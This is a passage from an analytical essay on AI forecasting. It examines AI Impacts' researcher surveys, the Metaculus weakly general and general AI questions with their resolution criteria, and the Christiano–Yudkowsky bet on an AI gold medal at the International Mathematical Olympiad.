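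Outsiders could grade the 2028 goal using 20 unpublished projects from laboratories other than OpenAI. The system would get each project's opening question, the same budget as the human team and no further human input. Reviewers from a third group would compare the papers without knowing who wrote them, and the goal would be met if they judged the system's paper at least as good as the human team's in 10 of the 20 projects. The reviewers would still have to decide what good research is, but they, rather than OpenAI, would determine whether the goal had been met.

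## Surveys of AI researchers: task lists and two definitions of human-level AI

Kurzweil's graders had to guess what he had meant. A survey can avoid that problem by giving every forecaster the same written definition before asking for a date. The best-known attempt with AI researchers is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In 2023 one group of researchers put human-level AI at 2047, while another, given a nearly equivalent description, put it at 2116.

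### Who answered, and how

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave of the survey, in 2016, when 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences replied. A second wave in 2022 had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which was widened to six conferences and journals and offered each participant $50. It received 2,778 replies in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a fourth wave. The team ran it in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

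The 2023 questionnaire covered 39 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each respondent saw four, so each task received about 250 estimates. Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab wanted to. This definition avoids the Othello problem of abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Unlike the AI Forecasting Dictionary, the survey by Grace and colleagues did not name a council to decide what a lab could do.

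The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The format affected forecasts for human-level AI, even though both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057.

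To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*),

where *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the milestone will be feasible by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The published median is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. Where the average curve is flat, a modest change of opinion can move that year a long way.

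### Every task, or every occupation

The two definitions of human-level AI are:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor exists when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

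Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. By 2023, both also came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The table gives the year in which the forecast probability of each reached 50%.

| Wave | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
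| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, although the forecasts put it later. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But the survey team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

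The gap is also too large for flat curves to explain. In 2023 the occupations group gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. The tasks group gave its milestone a 50% chance by 2047.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several explanations, which make different predictions.

One possible explanation is that only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If this explained the whole gap, giving the occupations group the same instruction would close it. Researchers would also have to put the chance of a disruption that blocks the milestone by 2047 at 70% or more for the 50% to shrink to 15%. That seems far too high, even allowing for wars and bans on research.

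A second explanation is that concrete examples make people more cautious. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. If this explanation is right, asking about full automation first should produce earlier dates for it, and asking about hard tasks before high-level machine intelligence should produce later dates for high-level machine intelligence. The task list offers some support, because the 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 2050, three years after they expected it to do every task better than people.

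Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", although the existing answers count against this. In 2016 the median North American respondent expected the job of AI researcher, which involves little physical work, to take about 124 years to automate, compared with 41 for surgeon. When the 2023 group named occupations likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics. If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish when both questions cover only work done at a computer.

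Finally, some respondents may have taken full automation to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction. They would then give much the same date if asked directly about adoption. Experts do make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment". I find this explanation and the effect of examples the most plausible of the four, but only an experiment that varied one feature at a time could separate them. According to Portfolio, the researchers were still unsure of the cause after the fourth wave.

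A real difference in difficulty can move the forecast date less than the change from tasks to occupations did. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a machine would match a typical person in most professions, and obtained a median of 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues based their definition on that one but deliberately made it stricter, and the 2016 wave's date was 2061, one or two decades later. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the change from tasks to occupations moved the date by 77 years when it should have had almost no effect.

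Wording mattered less for a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of it got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. For human-level AI, a range is safer than a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 data by combining the two questions, and put the chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

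### How far the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the predicted date for full automation moved 26 years later. The 26-year shift comes from small groups, 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and is probably very noisy.

Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. By late 2023 the dates had moved 13 and 48 years earlier, and in the 2024 wave they moved another 5 and 18 years earlier. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the 2023 shift, since authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The 48-year shift sounds larger than the change in belief behind it. Interpolating as before, the 2022 group gave full automation about a 33% chance by 2116, while the 2023 group gave it 50%, a rise of about 17 percentage points.

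Dates for narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. This is partly because faster progress takes more years off a distant date than off a near one. Even so, the headline change is a poor guide to how much researchers revised their forecasts for individual tasks.

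### Which tasks AI has reached

Only the narrow-task forecasts in these surveys can already be checked against what has happened. The table gives the key wording of eight tasks and the year by which respondents gave each a 50% chance of being achieved. "By 2033" marks tasks that the 2023 respondents expected within ten years.

| Task | Key wording | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
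| Putnam mathematics contest | "as well as the best human entrants" | By 2033 | Reached |
| Fine-tuning a language model | "without more input from humans" | By 2028 | Reached |
| Open problem in mathematics | "solve one without more input from humans" | 2050 | Reached |
| School history essay | "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 (in the 2016 wave) | Reached, on the 2016 meaning of "plagiarism" |
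| Python code for sorting | "concise, efficient, human-readable" | By 2033 | Depends on the reading |
| Machine-learning paper | "quality that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference" | 2042 | Undecidable |
| Best-selling fiction | "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 (2016 wave); by 2033 (2023 wave) | Undecidable |
| Folding laundry | "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | By 2033 | Undecidable without timings |

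The Putnam task is the most clearly defined, because the contest has fixed problems, a marking scheme and known human scores. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human scored 90. The contest's graders didn't mark the model's answers, but the 28-point margin is large enough to allow for some lenient marking.

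Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and the task requires only that this improve the model's score on a benchmark chosen beforehand. It sets no success rate, minimum gain or cost limit. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were independently handling 35% of requests to launch training runs, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated system that devised research ideas and ran the experiments. Because the bar is so low, this evidence is enough to count the task as achieved, about two years earlier than forecast.

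The respondents made their largest error on open problems in mathematics. In 2026, 24 years before the forecast date, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of conjectures that had stood for decades. The survey's test is whether a leading lab could do this within a year, and it would be hard to argue that none could, although the amount of human help behind some of the proofs is open to dispute.

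The essay task was fairly clear in 2016, when a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied text. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. That was three years before the forecast date. Many schools now also use software that tries to detect AI writing. If that software counts as a plagiarism detector, whether AI has completed the task depends on which detector is used.

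The Python task is ambiguous. The system must write a program that implements a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. If "given only" refers to the prompt, AI passed long ago. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase by November 2026. If it refers to everything the system has ever seen, today's models don't qualify, since their training data include many quicksort programs. The question dates from 2016, when the second reading was more natural.

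*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that an AI-written paper has passed peer review, but at a workshop attached to a leading conference, which is usually easier to get into than the main programme. In the study behind AI as Normal Technology's article, expert reviewers rejected the two AI-written papers. Neither result settles the question, because "could be accepted" might mean one acceptance in fifty attempts or one in two. Anyone could check the milestone if it named a conference and stated an acceptance rate.

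An AI could complete the best-seller task without writing well, because a book's sales also depend on its author's fame and its publisher's budget. A poor AI-written thriller might reach the list under a celebrity's name, while a better one might fail because readers avoid AI books. Respondents' forecasts of when AI would complete the task changed by at least 16 years between 2016 and 2023, but it isn't clear what they were forecasting.

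The laundry task is worded exactly, but a video of a robot folding shirts isn't enough to judge it until someone times a sample of shop staff on the same pile. Loose wording caused no problem for the fine-tuning task because AI had already met the standard on any sensible reading.

### Are researchers poor forecasters?

Critics of these surveys often object that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues largely agree, citing research in which subject experts forecast badly and the framing effects in their own data. Their respondents also disagree too much for many of them to be close to the truth. In 2016, for example, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

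All four tasks marked as reached in the table arrived before their even-odds dates, which suggests that researchers expected slower progress on intellectual work than actually occurred. That evidence is lopsided, though, because a task forecast for 2050 can already be early in 2026 but can't yet be late. A fairer test would use the 20 of 32 tasks that the 2016 respondents thought at least as likely as not to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. If the respondents were well calibrated, at least ten or so of those tasks should be feasible now. Counting them would require a ruling on each of the twenty, and there is no judge to make those rulings.

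Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when comparing more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, but they had done better than superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. So the objection may be right about researchers without giving much reason to prefer superforecasters, the usual alternative.

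The mix of respondents might explain some of the slowness. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Portfolio reports that the 2024 wave probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. Those researchers see new systems first, but they also have more reason to be enthusiastic about them.

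Accuracy in forecasting narrow tasks may be weak evidence of who is right about human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey of one-year forecasts, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. That survey's definition of human-level AI covered only cognitive tasks. The definition used by Grace and colleagues also covers manual work, and their 2023 respondents didn't expect a machine to be able to wire a new house until 2040.

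## Two Metaculus questions on general AI

Grace and colleagues gave researchers a one-sentence definition of human-level AI and left them to interpret it. The two most cited public forecasts of general AI use lists of tests instead. Both are questions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a probability distribution over dates and software combines the entries into a community forecast. Both questions opened in 2020 and were still open in the second half of 2026, when the community forecast had a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one.

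### The eight conditions

The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. It resolves when somebody publicly announces a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
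- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big");
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

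The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that resolves by the same criteria, reproduces its conditions. The system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges whose instructions are to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
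- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent kit, from written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU benchmark and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on its first attempt.

Both questions also require a "unified" system. Without that clause, a company could put a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player behind one menu and call the package general. Under the stronger question's criteria, the system should be integrated enough to, for example, describe its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. The clause dates from before coding agents. An agent today might write and train a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge, and under the current wording a judge could call the result either a bundle of specialized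 parts or a general system that made itself a tool.

The stronger question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest counts. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets all four conditions. Its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them. Or the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later.

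The second route doesn't require filming a robot with a model kit, but it relies on a company with an obvious interest in the answer. The committee has the same purpose as the expert council in the AI Forecasting Dictionary, but one of its members picks the other two.

### How four conditions combine

Each question resolves only when the last of its four conditions falls. If each has a 90% chance of being met by some date, and the four are independent, the chance that all are met is

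0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The four conditions aren't independent, because general progress in AI helps with all of them, and this correlation raises the chance that all four are met. For a forecaster who is 90% sure of each condition, that chance ranges from 60%, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 90%, if all four are always met or missed together. The forecaster can reasonably give any answer in that range, because nobody has measured the correlation.

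The effect on a median date is larger. For an even chance of meeting all four independent conditions, each must have about an 84% chance of being met. The median date for meeting all four is therefore well after the median for any single condition.

One unlikely condition can largely determine the chance that all four are met. Suppose that three conditions have a 99% chance each and the fourth has a 30% chance. The chance of meeting all four is then between 27% and 30%, however the conditions are correlated. Making the three easy conditions certain would barely change it. In this situation, a forecaster should ignore most AI news and study the hard condition.

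### Had AI met three of the four?

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the weaker question's conditions and only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Those are three different systems, so his claim, taken literally, fails the question's requirement for a single unified system. But a newer model can usually do what its predecessors did, so each condition is still worth checking separately.

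The SAT claim is the strongest. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in maths, around the 89th percentile. The criteria put the 75th percentile at 600 for 2016. They also require that the model be given only images of the exam pages. OpenAI did not apply this restriction, but current models read images well enough that it should no longer matter. Blockchain.News describes the threshold as "75% SAT performance", which confuses a percentile with a share of correct answers.

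Mollick is wrong to credit GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition. GPT-3 scored close to 90% on the original schemas, but the criteria require a robust version, such as the larger WinoGrande set. OpenAI reported WinoGrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4. Later systems very probably score above 90%, so Mollick's conclusion is still likely right.

The claim is weakest on the Turing test. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from 2023, describes a much harder format. In the 2018 final, four judges questioned four programs and four people over four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes with one program and one person. A program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus administrators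 have said they interpret the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

If GPT-4.5 kept its 73% rate in that format, it would fool at least two of four judges about 94% of the time. If longer and more expert questioning cut the rate to 30%, that would fall to about 35%. The five-minute experiment can't show which rate is more realistic. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test, and part of the disagreement comes from people having different tests in mind.

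The 2023 essay points out that even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by chance under the Loebner format. If the four judges can only guess, the probability that at least two guess wrong is 11/16, or 69%, so a program indistinguishable from a person would miss the medal in almost a third of contests. The criteria require a system that passes "reliably" but don't give a rate.

A further objection is that a judge can recognize a commercial chatbot however intelligent it is. Asked how to make a chemical weapon, it will reply with a stiff and recognizable refusal. It can also be too accurate. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a person asked for the population of Norway would say "no idea", while a program that gave the exact figure would look like a machine. A developer could probably train away both habits but, as with the bet between Kurzweil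 and Kapor, somebody has to want to do it. AI companies have good reasons not to sell a model that answers questions about chemical weapons and denies being a machine.

Mollick counted the remaining condition, Montezuma's Revenge, as unmet. The game is difficult for learning programs because the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A DeepMind program that beat people at many Atari games in 2015 scored nothing on this one. OpenAI's 2018 program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it trained on about two billion frames of play. The question's limit of 100 hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, roughly a ninetieth of what OpenAI's program used. A present-day model might do far better, since its training data presumably includes descriptions of the game, but the question can't resolve on that possibility.

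Mollick's count of three is therefore too high if it includes only conditions that somebody has demonstrated under the stated rules. Current systems could almost certainly meet two of the conditions. The Loebner-style test and the game are unresolved, mostly because nobody has seriously attempted them.

### A date that stayed two years away

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Mollick drew attention to this oddity in March 2026, citing a post by Stefan Schubert.

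The table shows how both medians changed over time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early ones. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the stronger question's medians for the start of 2025 and early 2026, and Longterm Wiki records both medians for 20 March 2026. Most of the rest come from copies of the Metaculus question pages. The third column shows how far in the future the weaker question's median was at the time.

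| Time of forecast | Weaker question | Wait | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | Not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 years | October 2031 |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | 23 months | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | – | – | November 2033 |
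| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 months | August 2032 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | About a year | November 2030 |

From the start of 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question stayed about two years away. It was also "a little over two years" away in March 2023, according to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023).

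Forecasters seem to have become somewhat more optimistic relative to their earlier forecast, even though their median date moved 18 months later. Around the start of 2025, the community put a 25% chance on a qualifying system by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. Drawing straight lines between those three points puts about 40% of the probability on dates that had passed by June 2026, when no such system had appeared. If forecasters had learned nothing else, their new median would be the date that splits the remaining 60% in half, which is the old 70% mark, in early 2029. The passing of time alone should therefore have moved the median about 27 months later, rather than 18.

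This calculation ignores changes in who was forecasting, and the lines between the points are a guess, but the main effect is robust to both. When a distribution has a long tail, each month that passes without the event removes probability from the near dates and leaves more on the distant ones, so the median can move later even when the news is good.

It is still strange that nothing had happened, given how much AI improved. The wait would stay constant if the chance of resolution were the same every month. With a monthly rate of λ, the median wait is ln 2/λ, so a 24-month wait corresponds to about 2.9% a month. If AI's abilities had been the main obstacle, the rate should have risen and the wait shrunk as the models got better. A flat rate makes more sense if resolution depends on whether somebody decides to hold the tests. That would make it another trivial pathway, like the Angry Birds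 contest that few people enter.

There is good evidence that nobody is holding the required Turing tests. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, in a format without judges, before the weaker question had even opened. A trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* asked when the actual Turing tests would happen and was told that none seemed to be planned. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the contest itself, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" 33 days after it opened, so nobody received a score. The weaker general-AI question stayed open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but that wording also left no organization responsible for running the test.

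However, the missing contest can't explain the movements, because forecasters brought the weaker question's date forward by almost 17 years between 2022 and 2023, when the contest had long since ended. Perhaps they didn't take the condition seriously at first and gave it more weight as the others became easy. That would make sense for a question that requires every condition to be met, since the hardest one matters more as the rest approach certainty. But the published medians don't show which condition forecasters were worrying about.

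For the stronger question, the hardest condition to meet is more likely to be assembling the model Ferrari. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers a two-hour test in which all the judges and human participants are experts on AI and its failings. In October 2025 its median was May 2029, four years before the stronger question's median of June 2033. Different people answered the two questions (175 forecasters for the Turing test and about 1,800 for general AI), but the gap still suggests that many of them expected something other than conversation to take longest.

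A fourth explanation is that forecasters follow the general mood about AI. The stronger question involves neither the Loebner Prize nor an Atari game, yet its median also moved over two years later during 2025. The year passing without such a system explains only part of that shift, since few people had expected one in 2025. Wiblin attributes the wider loss of confidence to technical disappointments. Models trained to reason about maths and code had not become equally good at messier work like booking a flight, and much of their improvement came from longer thinking time, which is expensive to extend. These are sensible reasons to expect slower progress towards AI that can do most jobs, but they have little to do with assembling a model car, which is one of the stronger question's requirements.

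The most recent change also seems to reflect forecasters' mood. Between about June 2026 and the latest figures, the median date for the weaker question moved earlier by more than nine months, and the median for the stronger question by 27 months. A revived Loebner contest or a serious attempt at Montezuma's Revenge might explain the change in the weaker question's median, but neither would have much effect on the stronger question's.

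### What happens when the criteria change

An early version of the weaker question required a system to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. That was a reasonable precaution in 2020, when people worried that a program might memorize the exam. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, and traders in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that nobody would remove SAT questions just to satisfy a forecasting site. The limit, if applied literally, might have disqualified nearly every leading model.

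Metaculus seems to have removed the limit. Some quotations of the criteria include it, while others end the sentence after the requirement to work from images. The date of the change is harder to establish, because people discussing the question in mid-2024 still treated the limit as in force, and someone may have just shortened a quotation.

Metaculus must have added or rewritten at least part of the stronger question's criteria after people had begun to forecast. The question opened in August 2020, but one of its four conditions uses APPS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The criteria also mention a "circa-2021" model kit.

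Such edits can improve a question but make its forecast history misleading. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that some system will meet every other condition by 2030, and an independent 20% chance that its developer will have respected the SAT limit. The joint forecast is 12%. If an administrator deletes the limit, the forecast should jump to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A reader of the graph would see what looks like a sudden increase in optimism. Anyone who entered 12% and never returned would eventually be scored on the revised question, although they had forecast the original.

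Removing the limit can't explain why the predicted date got later during 2025 and 2026, since an easier test should make it earlier. If the edit came during that period, the shift is even harder to explain.

A cleaner method is to leave the old question unchanged and open a new one, so that each record refers to one set of criteria. The creator of the expert-judged Turing test did this in 2022 after deciding that earlier definitions were out of date. The new question gets less attention, however, because most forecasters and nearly all journalists stay with the older and more famous one.

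### "AGI by 2033"

The most common complaint about the two questions is that people quote the forecasts without the criteria behind them. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus gives a 50% probability of AGI by 2033, but doesn't mention that the system must be able to assemble a model Ferrari. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that covers AI in depth, also leaves this out when he quotes the date for "strong AGI". Metaculus is partly responsible, because the question's web address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence", although its title now refers to a "general AI system".

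Most readers will take "AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly any job, and the date could be too early or too late as a forecast of that. All eight conditions are short tasks, so a system could pass them without being able to run a project for a month. A system that could do all office work might still fail the stronger question because it handled tools poorly, or fail both questions because its maker had trained it never to pose as a human.

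The forecasters may be answering the title too. In October 2025 the page for the weaker question listed five factors that users thought would affect the date, none of which concerned any of the four conditions. The factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, and the second was a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

Some of the forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In a linked question, forecasters estimate how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the latest median was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a system that can assemble the Ferrari and pass the other three tests. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the linked question. A superintelligent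 system might also exist for a while before anyone gave it the robotic hardware to assemble the car. A simpler explanation is that many forecasters have a general idea of "AGI" in mind and adjust it slightly for each question title.

Defenders of the questions reply that fixed criteria, even odd ones, make forecasts comparable over the years. The median forecast for the weaker question, for example, fell from 2042 to 2026 within about a year, which is some evidence of how opinion changed, provided that the wording stayed the same. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relies on expert consensus instead of the strict Metaculus criteria. That probably brings the verdict closer to what traders care about, but experts' idea of weak AGI can shift as AI improves, in which case prices from 2023 and 2025 refer to different things.

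The defence depends on the criteria staying fixed, so the edits matter a lot. It also assumes that earlier and later forecasters are comparable, but the weaker question began with about 20 forecasters and now has around 1,800. Metaculus could keep the long record and make it much easier to interpret by adding a separate question for each of the eight conditions, alongside the two existing questions that require all their conditions to be met. If the forecast date for the weaker question then moved later, readers could check whether forecasters had lost confidence in AI or had only noticed that nobody was trying to meet the condition on playing Montezuma's Revenge.

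## A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The Metaculus questions on general AI probably stayed open so long partly because nobody was running the tests they required. Tying a milestone to an event that happens anyway avoids that problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school-age mathematicians attempt six new problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold, and the cutoff changes from year to year.

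In 2021 and 2022, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this contest to turn a long argument about how abruptly AI would advance into a yes-or-no question. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold by 2025 was twice as likely as Christiano did. AI reached gold level in July 2025, but it is much less clear what that showed about AI.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

The two men borrowed their rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, which de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, announced on a forum for users of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Daniel Selsam, one of the founders, told Quanta Magazine that Olympiad problems were the hardest that smart people could learn to solve fairly reliably. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposed these rules:

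- the AI receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must produce a Lean proof that software can check within ten minutes;
- it gets no partial credit;
- it has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, like a human contestant, but may use any amount of computing power in that time;
- its makers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest, and it can't use the internet.

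The founders called this a preliminary proposal, and Selsam soon had doubts about parts of it. In May 2021, answering questions in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, 2021), he wrote that the open-source rule might not be feasible if the winner was one organization's billion-dollar model. He added that the committee would probably accept a win in ordinary mathematical prose, and asked people not to claim too much from past papers. All three issues came up again in the bet.

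### Finding a disagreement

Christiano expected AI progress to be fast but mostly continuous, with trends that forecasters could extrapolate. Yudkowsky thought trends might hold or break, and that nobody could tell which in advance. The *February 2022 Newsletter* from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, traces the bet to these different views.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a question that they disagreed on and that would resolve in time to be useful, and the Olympiad was the best they found. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. But he expected advanced AI to end the world, and a bet that paid out just before then would be of little use.

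In November 2021, Christiano initially thought the Grand Challenge was significantly more than five years away. He put the probability of success by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Christiano then read through ten recent IMO exams, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do. Four solved problems were enough for gold more often than he had remembered. Gold looked unlikely on four of the exams, tough but possible on another four, and within a machine's reach on two. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) settled on an 8% probability of gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% probability of solving the hardest problem in at least one of them. He took Yudkowsky's probability of gold to be 16%.

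They bet credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio between the two probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means somebody who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano agreed with a commenter that this was too strong as practical advice, because neither bettor had thought about the question for long. The bet was also likely to produce little information. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, so he would have needed about twenty similar bets to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio of bets for this reason.

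He also stated in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (an abrupt leap in AI's abilities) from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the first change implies that he thought a gold had a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. That makes the medal a weak indicator by Allan Dafoe's standard, because a good indicator would nearly always appear if transformative AI was coming by then.

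Yudkowsky thought a quick win at the Olympiad would be an early sign that his view was right. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano thought the result would have little bearing on their original dispute, because companies had invested too little in theorem proving for there to be a trend to extrapolate, and his claim about continuous progress concerned crowded fields.

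### Silver in 2024, and the loose ends

The bet's wording mattered little until an AI came close to a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in July 2024. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave the solutions 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold of 29.

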